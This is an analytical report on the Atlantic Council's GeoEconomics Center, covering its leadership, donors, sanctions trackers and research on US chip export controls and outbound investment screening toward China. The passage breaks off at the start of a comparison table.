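# The Atlantic Council GeoEconomics Center: its sanctions trackers and its analysis of chip export controls

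## What the center is, who runs it and who pays for it

The GeoEconomics Center is a research center within the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank founded in 1961. Its staff study how governments use economic power in foreign policy. They publish trackers, public datasets that they update as governments act. They also write about technology competition between the United States and China, including US limits on selling semiconductors and AI chips to Chinese buyers.

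### The tools it studies

The center's staff compiled the Atlantic Council's *Economic Statecraft Lexicon*, a dictionary of the field. The lexicon starts from David Baldwin's definition of "economic statecraft" as the use of economic means to pursue foreign policy goals, and adds national security and economic security as goals. Economic security includes protecting critical industries at home, so under this broader definition a tariff that shelters a domestic chip factory can count as statecraft even if no foreign government changes its behaviour. "Geoeconomics" is the wider term, covering the whole overlap of economics and finance with foreign policy and national security.

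Sanctions are legal restrictions on dealings with named people, firms, ships, sectors or countries. In February 2022, for example, the G7 governments blocked Russia's central bank from using more than $300 billion of its assets. An asset freeze suspends the owner's right to move or spend property without transferring ownership, so Russia still owns the money.

Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so. The US Commerce Department has used them to limit Russia's supply of military equipment for the war in Ukraine. They can apply even when nothing crosses a border. For example, an American firm that shares controlled technology with a foreign engineer in its California office has made a "deemed export" and may need a licence.

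A tariff is a tax on goods crossing a border, usually imports. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents had used mainly for sanctions. Investment screening is government review of foreign purchases of domestic firms. Most countries consider mainly national security, while Canada and Australia also consider whether a deal brings a net economic benefit. Governments can also offer rewards, such as aid, loans and trade preferences, and the center's staff say they coined the term "positive economic statecraft" for these.

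The center's work on China involves two separate American blacklists. One is the Specially Designated Nationals list, kept by the Treasury Department's sanctions office, OFAC. Once OFAC lists a company, Americans may not do business with it, and its property in the United States is frozen. The ban also reaches many deals between foreigners, because dollar payments usually pass through US banks. Under secondary sanctions, the US government can penalise foreigners for dealing with a listed party even when no American is involved.

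The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, runs the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled goods to a foreign organisation on the list, and BIS often refuses. Being listed does not freeze the organisation's assets or stop Americans from buying its products or handling its payments. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center give the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei and Russia's Gazprom as examples of listed organisations. A third list, also under OFAC, bars Americans from trading the securities of certain Chinese military and surveillance companies, so a Chinese firm can be on one of these lists but not the other two.

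The lists also change at different rates. CSIS, another Washington think tank, reported in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, then added none between October 2025 and late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. A count of Treasury designations alone would leave out both the earlier additions and the pause.

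The lexicon is reliable on most of this, but it contains at least one serious error. Its entry for "Specially Designated National" defines the term as covering "United States persons". Most people and firms with that designation are foreign, and US persons must not deal with them, as the Atlantic Council correctly explains elsewhere on the same page. The staff refer readers to the relevant authorities for anything that matters legally.

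### From pandemic trackers to economic statecraft

The center's team began work in March 2020, as the COVID-19 crisis broke, and its first products dealt more with money and economic recovery than with coercion. *GeoEconomics Center*, a chapter of the Atlantic Council's annual report for 2021, lists three early trackers, which covered central bank digital currencies (state money in digital form), economic recovery from the pandemic, and quantitative easing (bond-buying by central banks to push money into an economy). In October 2020 the team added a series on US economic measures against China. The center formally launched in December 2020 at an event with Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank.

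The center has kept the same three lines of work since. The first is the future of capitalism, to which the staff later added "and trade". The second is the future of money, meaning digital currencies, stablecoins (privately issued tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) and payment systems. The third is economic statecraft, which has its own unit, the Economic Statecraft Initiative. In November 2021 the Council scheduled the initiative's official launch for the following month. Its brief included illicit finance, investment security and export controls. Most of the center's sanctions work comes from this unit.

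Hosting events is a large part of the center's work. For the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in April 2025, the Atlantic Council (2025) announced forty-five events, with more than twenty finance ministers and central bank governors due to take part. This access helps researchers learn what officials are thinking, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those officials.

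### Who runs it

Josh Lipsky has led the center from the start. The Atlantic Council's *Josh Lipsky* profile lists him as vice president and chair of international economics for the whole Council, and senior director of the center. He became the first holder of the chair in April 2025. Lipsky is a lawyer by training who worked on Capitol Hill and at *The Daily Show*, helped plan President Obama's trips to G20 and G7 summits, and advised the State Department's head of public diplomacy. He then went to the IMF as an adviser and speechwriter to Lagarde, who then ran the Fund. His background in explaining economic policy to governments and the public fits the center's style of short, chart-led commentary.

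Lipsky's fullest recent account of the field is *Geoeconomics, Rediscovered* (2026), published in the IMF's magazine in June. He argues that mixing economics with security was normal for most of US history and that the three decades after the Cold War were the exception. Much of the world never separated the two. When he explained the term "geoeconomics" to a Brazilian financial official in 2024, the official replied, "Here in Brazil, we just call that policy."

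Lipsky's main historical case is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949. Its members, eventually 17 countries besides the United States by Lipsky's count, agreed on lists of restricted goods that included computers and their processors. In 1952 they set up a sister body with stricter rules for China. Companies evaded the controls, and allies quarrelled over what belonged on the lists. The Toshiba-Kongsberg scandal of the late 1980s revealed that the Soviet Union had earlier obtained parts that made its submarines quieter. Lipsky still judges the system effective overall, though he does not measure what it denied the Soviet Union.

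He is more careful about applying the lesson today. During the Cold War, the United States could outproduce its adversary, and the manufacturing rival that caught up in the 1980s was Japan, an ally. China now makes roughly 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods and the United States about 16 percent. If CoCom worked because of allied discipline and American industrial strength, a modern version has less of that strength to rely on.

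Lipsky calls the 2022 freeze of Russia's reserves the most important geoeconomic decision of the decade so far, but he also sees downsides. The number of pilot projects for cross-border payments has doubled since then, and nearly all of them are outside the dollar and euro systems. The freeze probably explains some of that growth, but it is hard to say how much because central banks were already experimenting with digital currencies in 2020, when the center began tracking them. The essay also criticizes how US officials justify economic measures. Two successive commerce secretaries have liked to say that economic security is national security, which Lipsky rephrases as "National security is whatever we say it is." He warns that a government that can justify any measure this way leaves businesses unable to plan and invites cronyism.

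It is less clear who now directs the Economic Statecraft Initiative under him. Kimberly Donovan, a former head of intelligence at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, still held the post in February 2025, according to her witness biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Kimberly Donovan*. The Atlantic Council's profile, also titled *Kimberly Donovan*, now describes her as a former director. She heads client advisory and analytics in a sanctions compliance practice at the bank Citi and remains a nonresident senior fellow of the initiative. The Council's page *The Economic Statecraft Initiative* named no current director in October 2026. Maia Nikoladze, who co-wrote the lexicon, wrote the initiative's analysis of a new US sanctions bill in July 2026. Elsewhere in the center, Charles Lichfield is director of economic foresight and analysis, and Madeline Chalecki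 leads the work on trade and tariffs.

An Atlantic Council view on chips may come from the GeoEconomics Center or from either of two other parts of the Council. The Global China Hub, led by Melanie Hart, focuses on China. The GeoTech Center starts from technology and data. It belongs to a separate group of technology programs under Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who previously worked on AI policy at the National Science Foundation, according to her DFRLab profile. The GeoEconomics Center starts from economic tools such as controls and tariffs, and examines their purpose, whom they affect and what they cost. The staff overlap, and Hart joined the center's podcast in May 2026 to discuss the Trump–Xi summit.

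### Who pays

The center's money comes through the Atlantic Council, which publishes a list of its donors each year, grouped by donation range. The table lists some of the donors from the Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026), which covers cash received during 2025.

| Kind of donor | $1 million or more | $250,000–$999,999 | $50,000–$249,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | UAE embassy; US Department of Defense; US Department of State | United Kingdom; Norway; Sweden; Taiwan's office in Washington | Canada; Denmark; Saudi Arabia; Kuwait |
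| Defence | MITRE | Saab; Airbus; General Atomics; Northrop Grumman | Lockheed Martin; RTX; Palantir |
| Technology | none | Amazon Web Services; Google | Microsoft; Meta; Qualcomm; Nvidia |
| Banks and payments | none | Bank of America; Mastercard | Citigroup; BNP Paribas; Santander; Visa |
| Digital currency | none | Circle; Coinbase | Ripple; Paxos; Solana Foundation |

Two chipmakers are on the donor list. Qualcomm gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Nvidia, whose H20 and H200 processors are central to the argument over exports to China, gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Together they gave less than $350,000, which is under 1% of the roughly $39 million in revenue that the organisation's own figures imply for 2019. Several larger donors also have a stake in the subject. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta buy huge numbers of AI chips and design some of their own, and Taiwan makes most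 advanced chips. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of work on AI risk and gave at least $1 million.

Donors and subject matter overlap most in the center's work on money. Its staff write about stablecoins and press for US standards on digital assets, and the Council takes money from companies that issue and trade these assets.

The Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* requires every donor to accept that the Council controls the content and conclusions of sponsored work. Under the policy, publications represent their authors' views, and the Council as an organisation takes no positions on particular matters. That last point is true only in a narrow sense, because the center declares on its own page a belief in free markets and international cooperation. In 2025 the Atlantic Council also described its work as resting on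 the idea that the United States must lead with allies or become a bystander.

The most thorough criticism comes from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it considers an overly militarised US foreign policy. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money*, which adds up the donor lists of 50 American think tanks for 2019 to 2023, ranks the Atlantic Council first for money from both foreign governments ($20.8 million) and Pentagon contractors ($10.2 million). The Council again received the most contractor money in 2024, at $2.53 million, according to the institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026).

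These totals are probably too low, since the researchers used the lowest figure in each range. The Atlantic Council's own figures also suggest an undercount, since an older statement put its income from foreign governments at about $5.5 million for 2019 alone, or 14 percent of revenue, while the Quincy count averages $4.2 million a year. The term "Pentagon contractor" is used loosely here, though, and includes consultancies such as Deloitte and McKinsey.

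It is much harder to show whether the money changes what the Council publishes, and the Quincy Institute researchers write that their data imply no causation. Their best evidence is a single episode. Leaked emails revealed that the Council had let the UAE's ambassador comment on a draft report about US policy toward Iran. Barry Pavel, then head of the Council's international security center, replied that staff hear donors' opinions and pass them to the authors, and that other donors had seen the draft too. The author accepted some of the ambassador's smaller changes and kept her main argument. Even so, few readers of the Council's independence policy would expect a donor to comment on a draft before publication.

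A second dispute concerned disclosure. In January 2023 CNBC added a note to a column after learning that Abu Dhabi's state oil company and the renewable energy firm Masdar were major sponsors of the Council's energy forum. The network said nobody had told it of the relationship before publication. The Council's spokesman, Richard Davidson, told Responsible Statecraft (2023), the Quincy Institute's magazine, that the sponsors' names were on the Council's website, in its annual report and on signs at the event. This was a fair answer to a charge of secrecy, but those disclosures did little to inform the column's readers.

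The Council discloses more about its donors than many of its peers do. Of the 75 think tanks in Quincy's enlarged tracker, 30 disclose nothing. The Council also says that it takes no money from the Russian or Chinese governments, and that a committee of its board must approve gifts from any other foreign government. But five anonymous donors together gave at least $1.75 million in 2025. The Council allows anonymity only as an exception for individuals, and outsiders cannot check this. The honor roll also doesn't match donors to programs, so a reader cannot tell whether money from Nvidia or Taiwan went to the people who write about chips.

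## The Global Sanctions Dashboard and the other trackers

The Global Sanctions Dashboard began as a monthly count of the names governments added to and removed from their sanctions lists. *Global Sanctions Dashboard* (Albanese, 2021) presented the first edition on 12 February, with data for January. Michael Albanese, then a research consultant at the center, worked with Castellum.AI, a firm that collects sanctions lists and other watchlists. They hoped comparing the lists would help officials see where governments could act together.

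### How the counts work

Castellum.AI takes each list from the government that issues it, puts the entries into a common format and pulls out details such as ID numbers and addresses. In early 2021 its database held more than 600 watchlists covering over 200 countries, and the firm updated them every five minutes. Besides sanctions lists, the database held many others, including export control lists, most-wanted lists, and lists of firms barred from public contracts and of politically exposed persons, meaning people whose public positions make corruption a particular risk. The published method does not specify which of these lists went into the dashboard's totals. The early articles deal mostly with the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada and Switzerland. The staff added Qatar, Palestine, India and Bangladesh in April 2021, and had added Iran's own sanctions by February 2022.

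An entry is one record of a person, company, ship or army unit on one list, so a general whom three governments sanction has three entries. Most governments give each record an ID number, so Castellum.AI can compare a list with its earlier version and see which records were added or removed. Canada, France and Russia do not use unique IDs. For Canada, the firm can check government press releases, but French and Russian officials often change a record by deleting it and entering it again, so a small correction can look like a delisting and a new listing.

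In the dashboard's second edition, Albanese reported that the United States had made 96 listings and no delistings in the Trump administration's last month, nearly half of all listings by major powers. Over the next month, under President Biden, it made 28 listings and one delisting. The 71 percent drop in new listings looks like a broad retreat from sanctions.

The fall in listings reflects a real change of policy, but mainly toward Iran. In January the Trump administration had listed five people and 36 entities under its Iran program, which Biden's team then left alone while it considered new nuclear talks. If all 41 names are among the 96, other listings fell from 55 to 28, or by about half.

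They are more useful for comparing governments. In February 2021 the United States was the only one sanctioning Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. A month later Canada, Britain and the EU joined it, each listing the same four people and one entity on the same day. The lists also differ in purpose. Friedlander and Albanese (2021) found in *Global Sanctions Dashboard* that India, Qatar and Bangladesh mostly list militant groups at home. A worldwide total therefore mixes foreign policy with domestic policing.

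The main weakness is that every entry has the same weight. A small trader counts as much as a central bank, although freezing the bank's assets may shake a whole economy. Large batches of minor changes can also dominate the totals. The Atlantic Council's *Global Sanctions Dashboard* (2022) recorded that OFAC removed 494 Colombian names in 2021, mostly from its list of drug traffickers. The largest batch came after the State Department revoked the terrorist designation of the FARC, a guerrilla army that had ceased to be a military organisation four years earlier. By number, this was far bigger than anything the United States did in the dashboard's first two months.

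Clerical mistakes also affect the figures. In March 2021 OFAC listed a Myanmar infantry division that it had already listed in 2018, then removed the duplicate three days later. This added one listing and one delisting to the figures, though the division's legal position hadn't changed. OFAC also confused two Italian businessmen, both named Alessandro Bazzoni, with someone connected to Venezuela, and took them off the list at the end of March. Friedlander and Albanese reported these errors, and their explanations help in interpreting the monthly figures.

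### Russia, and the end of the monthly data

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the dashboard. By May, after requests from readers, *Global Sanctions Dashboard* (Lichfield, Nikoladze and Busch 2022) had put the Russian entities sanctioned by Western governments into a searchable database. Most of them were on only one government's list, and the database is much more useful than a monthly total to an official trying to close such gaps. For example, Alfa-Bank, Russia's fourth-largest financial institution, was under sanctions from the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Canada and Australia but not the EU.

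In the same edition, Lichfield and colleagues wrote optimistically that export controls were beginning to take effect, that two major tank plants had stopped work for lack of foreign parts, and that continuing shortages were likely to degrade Russia's military. The center's later work does not support this optimism. The Atlantic Council's *Russia Sanctions Database*, a separate product whose latest analysis runs to December 2025, puts Russia's output of 152-millimetre artillery shells in 2024 at 1.3 million, more than four times the 2022 figure. Russian weapons still contain Western parts, which arrive through intermediaries in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

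That analysis measures sanctions against three aims: cutting Russia's export revenue, reducing its ability to fight, and hurting its economy. It concludes that "sanctions are achieving the G7's stated objectives", but this conflicts with its own finding on the second aim, that export controls have not significantly constrained the war effort. The evidence on revenue supports the conclusion better. Oil and gas income fell 22 percent in the first eleven months of 2025, though the analysis also attributes this to low world prices, a stronger rouble and Ukrainian drone strikes.

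The essays are also newer than the data. The staff last updated the database in November 2024 and now call it static, so it omits the October 2025 US sanctions on the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil, which the accompanying essay discusses at length.

The nearest rival, the Sanctions Tracker from Brookings (2022), another Washington think tank, stopped even earlier. Brookings launched it three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and published the current edition in July 2023, with data to 26 June. Like the center's Russia database, it is too old to show who is under sanctions today. It covers only Russia, and only sanctions on named people and entities, but it is easier to check. Users can download a spreadsheet with a tab for each government, and many rows give the legal authority and the official reason for a listing. The Global Sanctions Dashboard covered much more, including countries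 that Western governments sanction and the sanctions those countries impose themselves.

The dashboard's longer editions became less frequent and more thematic. *Global Sanctions Dashboard* (Donovan, Nikoladze and colleagues, October 2023) covered Iran's support for Hamas and the UAE's role in sanctions evasion. The latest identifiable in-depth edition, a case study of how Hamas raises and moves money, appears to date from early 2024.

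The Atlantic Council's *Global Sanctions Dashboard* page now describes three series. *Sanctions Brief* carries short posts on new measures, *Axis of Evasion* covers trade among heavily sanctioned states, and the in-depth analysis is meant to appear twice a year. The newest posts listed are an *Axis of Evasion* article on Iran from 1 July 2025 and a brief on Uyghur forced labour from 29 July 2025. None of the three series is a monthly count, and there is no sign that the center still updates the original counts. Castellum.AI still publishes its own yearly figures, and its *2025 Sanctions Year in Review* is the fifth in that series.

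### The Axis of Evasion

As the center's staff moved from counts to essays, they shifted their focus from who is on the sanctions lists to how those listed evade sanctions. Kimberly Donovan, then director of the Economic Statecraft Initiative, and Maia Nikoladze set out the core argument in a March 2024 Atlantic Council article on Chinese purchases of Iranian and Russian oil.

Iranian tankers sail with their transponders off, and the oil is relabelled on arrival in China as Malaysian or Middle Eastern. Small independent refineries known as "teapots" buy about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports. Donovan and Nikoladze think the refineries pay in renminbi through small banks such as the Bank of Kunlun, which is already under US sanctions, so that China's large international banks avoid the risk. Iran cannot easily spend renminbi outside China, so it buys Chinese machinery and electronics or leaves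 the money in Chinese banks. Russia adopted similar methods after the G7 capped the price of its crude at $60 a barrel in December 2022.

Donovan extended the argument to North Korea on 20 February 2025, before a commission that advises Congress on China. Donovan (2025), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, spoke in a personal capacity but drew on her team's research. She described three shared methods:

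- **Shipping.** The "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers with hidden owners had grown to 17 percent of all oil tankers. It carried 90 percent of Russia's seaborne crude exports.
- **Payments.** Russia and Iran trade in renminbi and use front companies to reach dollars and euros. North Korean hackers turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money with help from agents in China and Hong Kong.
- **Barter.** A Chinese company sent car parts to Iran in 2021 for $2 million worth of pistachios. North Korea is thought to send Russia weapons in exchange for food and oil, which leaves no payment for investigators to trace.

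The evidence is strongest on oil. Chinese customs recorded no crude imports from Iran in 2024, while imports from Malaysia rose 28 percent and exceeded what Malaysia can produce. Some of that oil must have come from elsewhere, and Iran is the obvious candidate.

The financial evidence is thinner, partly because China publishes so little. Iran reportedly earned $53 billion from oil exports in 2023 and bought $10 billion of goods from China. Donovan subtracted the second figure from the first and said Iran would have to launder the remaining $43 billion to use it. Her calculation assumes that oil money paid for all the Chinese goods, and leaves out any renminbi that Iran keeps in Chinese banks, a possibility she had raised in 2024. The $43 billion is better read as an upper limit on laundering than as an estimate of it.

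Donovan's inference about India was more speculative. Leaked documents reported by the *Financial Times* described a Russian plan to spend about $1 billion in rupees on sensitive Indian technology. Donovan thought it "reasonable to assume" that the plan had succeeded, because India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of such technology. The trade figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with ordinary sales by Indian firms unconnected to the plan.

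The axis is more a set of overlapping arrangements than an alliance with a common plan. Most of the dealings Donovan described run between China and one partner at a time, and China has commercial reasons for them. It saved a reported $10 billion in 2023 by buying oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The other members also have direct links, including arms deals and a connection between Russian and Iranian bank card systems. But Donovan acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether Beijing knowingly took part in Iran's laundering scheme.

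China's caution also supports the looser reading. After the United States threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions in December 2023, three of China's four largest banks stopped taking payments from sanctioned Russian companies. Russian imports from China fell 1 percent in the first half of 2024 because of payment problems. Donovan took this as proof of American leverage, since Chinese banks need dollars more than they need Russian customers. But the fall was small, and she noted that the banks eventually found workarounds.

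Her recommendations followed from treating the four countries as a network. She wanted Congress to require a single strategy for all of them, pay for more sanctions investigators, and help identify the tankers' real owners. She also asked for a review of Hong Kong's system for clearing dollar payments, which US authorities do not directly supervise. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* takes a similar view of China's role, calling China "the decisive enabler" of evasion. Donovan had been one of the commission's witnesses, so this is not independent confirmation.

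The series continued after the last post listed on the dashboard page. The Atlantic Council's *From drones to rocket fuel, China and Russia are helping Iran*, written during the 2026 war with Iran, applies the idea to weapons production. Iran gave Russia drone designs and parts, and by 2025 Russia had moved about 90 percent of the assembly to its own territory. Ukraine's president has since said that Russia is supplying finished drones to Iran.

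### Oil, currencies and China's economy

The center's most current sanctions tracker is the Energy Sanctions Dashboard, which its staff and the Council's Global Energy Center launched in October 2025. It tracks barrels of crude oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, which together supplied almost 14 percent of world crude exports in 2025, according to the shipping data firm Kpler. In the Atlantic Council's *Energy Sanctions Dashboard* (2026), last updated on 21 May, the staff calculate that China saved up to $28.8 million a day on this oil when discounts peaked in 2025.

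Tracking oil flows can show some changes that counting sanctioned names misses. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Washington issued temporary waivers for Russian crude, and imports of that crude rose about 41 percent in March from the month before. A count of listings and delistings would have missed this change because a waiver removes nobody from a sanctions list. However, the oil data don't always identify the buyer. Recorded Chinese imports of Iranian crude fell in 2025 while purchases by unknown buyers rose, and the staff assume that much of the unidentified oil also went to China.

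The Central Bank Digital Currency Tracker is older and broader. The center's team published the first version in April 2020, and the interactive version opened in July 2021 with 81 countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *New analysis shows over 90% of global economy exploring a central bank digital currency* (2021). Sources differ on its current size. The center's page on digital currencies gives 130 countries with 98 percent of world GDP, but that figure is old. Eco's company blog post *CBDC Updates 2026* (2026) reports 146 countries and currency unions as of October 2026, and also gives 134 as the number of countries exploring such currencies. Most of these governments are far from issuing one. Axios' *CBDC pilots in 49 countries* (2025) cites the tracker's July 2025 update, which counted a record 49 countries with pilots and three full launches, in the Bahamas, Jamaica and Nigeria.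 The center also tracks cryptocurrency rules in 60 large economies.

US financial sanctions depend on the dollar's central role in world payments, and the Atlantic Council's *Dollar Dominance Monitor* tracks how secure that role is. The staff updated it after the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The dollar makes up 58 percent of the world's foreign reserves and the euro 20 percent. The monitor also compares major currencies, including the renminbi, rupee and rouble, on six qualities that a reserve currency needs, and covers possible alternatives to Western payment systems. China's cross-border payment system, CIPS, had 193 direct participants in December 2025 and handled over $26 trillion in 2024. mBridge, which links the digital currencies of China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, is much smaller. It had carried $55 billion in total by November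 2025, up from $22 million in 2022.

Researchers at China Pathfinder, a joint project with the research firm Rhodium Group, score China against open market economies in six areas, including openness to portfolio investment. They published the first annual scorecard in October 2021. Lipsky presented it as a way to test two popular views, that China was steadily liberalising and that its liberalisation had always been an illusion, both of which he considers wrong. The project can show whether China's economy is becoming more or less market-based, but it does not measure the effect of any sanction or control.

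### No tracker for export controls

None of these products is devoted to export controls, and the Council's sanctions page doesn't feature a tracker for them. The page highlights the *Energy Sanctions Dashboard* and the Russia database. Castellum.AI's database had a category for export control lists, but the Global Sanctions Dashboard's monthly articles were about sanctions. The center's staff write about export controls chiefly in the Russia essays, the Axis of Evasion series and their commentary on chips.

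This is a significant gap, because the two tools often work together. In a November 2024 Atlantic Council article, Donovan described a single round of US measures against Russia's suppliers in which the Treasury sanctioned 275 people and entities, the State Department sanctioned another 120, and the Commerce Department added 40 foreign entities to its Entity List. The Entity List additions matter most to people who follow technology, and they have to look for such additions in BIS notices or in a separate count such as the one by CSIS.

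## Its research on semiconductors and competition with China

The center's fullest account of the chip controls is *United States–China semiconductor standoff*, a March 2023 brief by Jeremy Mark and Dexter Tiff Roberts, published jointly with the Global China Hub. Mark and Roberts used press reports, government documents, industry figures and a few interviews, and did not build a dataset or model of their own. The brief is most useful as a description of the chip industry just after the United States changed its policy.

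### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued new rules on chip exports to China. They restrict sales of advanced chips, chiefly those used for AI and supercomputing. They also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, so that Chinese firms cannot easily make the same chips themselves. The rules apply to factories in other countries that use this equipment to make advanced chips for Chinese customers. Finally, they limit what "US persons" (citizens and permanent residents) may do to help produce advanced chips in China. This limit is legally a licence requirement, but BIS generally presumes that it will refuse applications, and Mark and Roberts call it a ban.

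The rule on people had the fastest effect. Hundreds of engineers from American equipment makers, including Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, suddenly left their posts at leading Chinese chip companies. The rule also damaged China's long campaign to recruit foreign engineers, because many of the Taiwanese and Chinese specialists it had attracted held US green cards.

Mark and Roberts trace the policy to a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given three weeks earlier. The United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips, but Sullivan said it must now keep "as large a lead as possible". This made slowing China a goal in itself, whereas the earlier aim had allowed China to advance as long as America did too.

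The administration denied that it wanted to cripple China's chip industry, and Mark and Roberts thought the rules were narrow enough to make the denial believable. China imported more than $430 billion of chips in 2021, and they expected the controls to affect only a small part of that trade. Equipment makers had more to lose, since about a third of equipment sales at both Applied Materials and Lam Research went to China before the controls.

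### Holding China back and running faster

Mark and Roberts borrow two labels from Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official. "Keep-away" policies, such as export controls, hold China back, while "run-faster" policies strengthen the industry at home. The largest run-faster policy is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, with $52 billion for American chipmaking. The US share of world chip manufacturing had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020. Mark and Roberts expected the act to narrow the gap with Taiwan and South Korea but not close it. The new factories would need an estimated 50,000 more engineers within five years, and most of their suppliers would still be in Asia.

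The two policies can conflict, since lost sales in China leave American firms with less to spend on research. Mark and Roberts cite a worst case in which US chip sales to China fall to zero. American firms would then lose $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs, and have $12 billion a year less for research and development. The brief credits these figures to the "American Chamber of Commerce", but they come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Semiconductors Fact Sheet*. The Chamber is a business lobby whose members want to keep selling to China. It wrote the underlying study with Rhodium Group, which later worked on the center's Taiwan reports. That study gives a range of $54 billion to $124 billion for lost output.

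The $83 billion estimate assumes the loss of every sale, including sales of ordinary chips that the October 2022 controls don't restrict, so it doesn't measure the cost of those controls. A newer estimate from ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, is similar, with losses of about $77 billion in sales in the first year, $14 billion in research spending and more than 80,000 jobs. ITIF also wants export controls kept to a minimum, so its estimate is only modest support for the $83 billion figure.

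ITIF estimates that South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion of the lost American sales, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, compared with $9 billion for firms in mainland China. If these estimates are roughly right, America's allies would have a strong commercial reason not to join the American controls. Mark and Roberts worried about this "backfill" problem.

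### Taiwan, South Korea and China

Taiwan sends about 60 percent of its chip output to China, but it is less exposed to the controls than that share suggests. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, had already lost much of its Chinese business when the first Trump administration cut off Huawei, and by 2022 China accounted for only 10 percent of its sales. Most other Taiwanese manufacturers make simpler chips that the new rules do not cover. Taiwan's government accepted the controls and welcomed TSMC's $40 billion project in Arizona, although some opposition politicians feared that the project would hollow out the industry at home.

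Mark and Roberts considered South Korea's position more dangerous because its companies made so many of their chips in China. SK Hynix produced half of its DRAM, the working memory in computers, in Wuxi. Samsung made 40 percent of its NAND chips, which store data, in Xi'an. Both plants depended on one-year US waivers for their equipment. China had also punished South Korea economically for agreeing in 2016 to host an American missile defence system.

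The controls target China, but chipmakers elsewhere depend on it to assemble, package and test many of their chips, including some made in the United States. Mark and Roberts warned that this dependence could become a serious weakness if relations got worse, and it did in October 2025. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, Beijing blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, and carmakers ran short of parts.

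They consider limits on China's most advanced chips "fully justified", but want the government to keep them narrow, and to consult industry and get allies' agreement first. They would bring Europe into the "Chip 4", a proposed group of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, mainly because only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. They also suggest building chip-packaging plants in Mexico and making it easier for foreign engineering students, including Chinese ones, to study and work in the United States.

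The brief's most debatable claim is that economic ties restrain Beijing, so cutting too many of them would make conflict more likely. These ties plausibly restrain Taiwan's leaders, who value the trade. But the brief contains little evidence that they restrain China's leaders, who increased military pressure on Taiwan while the trade continued.

### How the forecasts held up

Mark and Roberts expected more controls soon, and for two years they were right. BIS tightened the chip limits in October 2023, which restricted processors that Nvidia had redesigned for China to comply with the 2022 rules. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips and added 140 names to the Entity List. The second Trump administration then eased parts of the policy by allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 and later its H200, and additions to the Entity List stopped for months.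 The brief's forecast covered only the near future, so the later easing does not refute it, but Mark and Roberts paid little attention to what might lead Washington to loosen controls.

They also thought limits on American investment in China very likely, and Biden ordered them in August 2023, five months after the brief appeared.

The brief's forecast of trouble with allies was only partly right. Japan and the Netherlands cooperated more than it had suggested, and both had new controls on chipmaking equipment in force by September 2023, though neither copied the American rule on personnel. South Korea's experience was closer to the forecast. The US government made the waivers for Korean plants in China open-ended in October 2023, withdrew them in 2025, and then replaced them with yearly approvals, so the companies are again planning one year at a time.

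### Sand in the Silicon

The proposal for investment limits came from *Sand in the Silicon* (2022), a paper that the center had published six months earlier with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, and Emily Kilcrease of CNAS wrote the paper. Both had worked in government on CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American firms, and they wanted a counterpart for American investment abroad.

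Their argument starts from a gap in export controls. BIS can stop an American firm from sending a chip design to China, but a good chip factory also needs capital and experienced managers, and an investment can bring both. Their example is Huawei, which was on the Entity List. They wrote that Americans could still legally invest in it. This slightly overstates the gap, because a 2021 order had already barred Americans from trading Huawei's public securities, though not from taking private stakes.

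They proposed to close the gap in two stages. During the first 12 to 18 months, American investors would have to notify the government of any stake in a Chinese firm whose products would be subject to export controls if made in the United States. Officials lacked reliable information about such deals and would need it to persuade allies. The government would also ban all investment in Chinese firms making technology under the US arms embargo, and would expand the Treasury's list of Chinese companies whose securities Americans may not trade.

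In the second stage, officials would review individual investments across the Chinese chip industry, from design software to manufacturing equipment. The review would cover only "smart money", meaning investments that bring control, a board seat, a say in decisions or access to technical information. Officials would consider how much each deal helped China, whether the Chinese firm could find the money elsewhere, and whether allies were willing to adopt similar controls. They would normally refuse deals involving technology that the United States controls for national security reasons.

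Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease rejected two other uses of screening that members of Congress favoured. They preferred to address human rights abuses with existing sanctions. They also argued that screening would do little to bring supply chains home, because blocking a factory in China does not make a factory in America profitable.

The Treasury's final rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It shares the paper's main aim but works differently.

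| | Sand in the Silicon | Treasury rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Treasury, separately from CFIUS | Treasury, separately from CFIUS |
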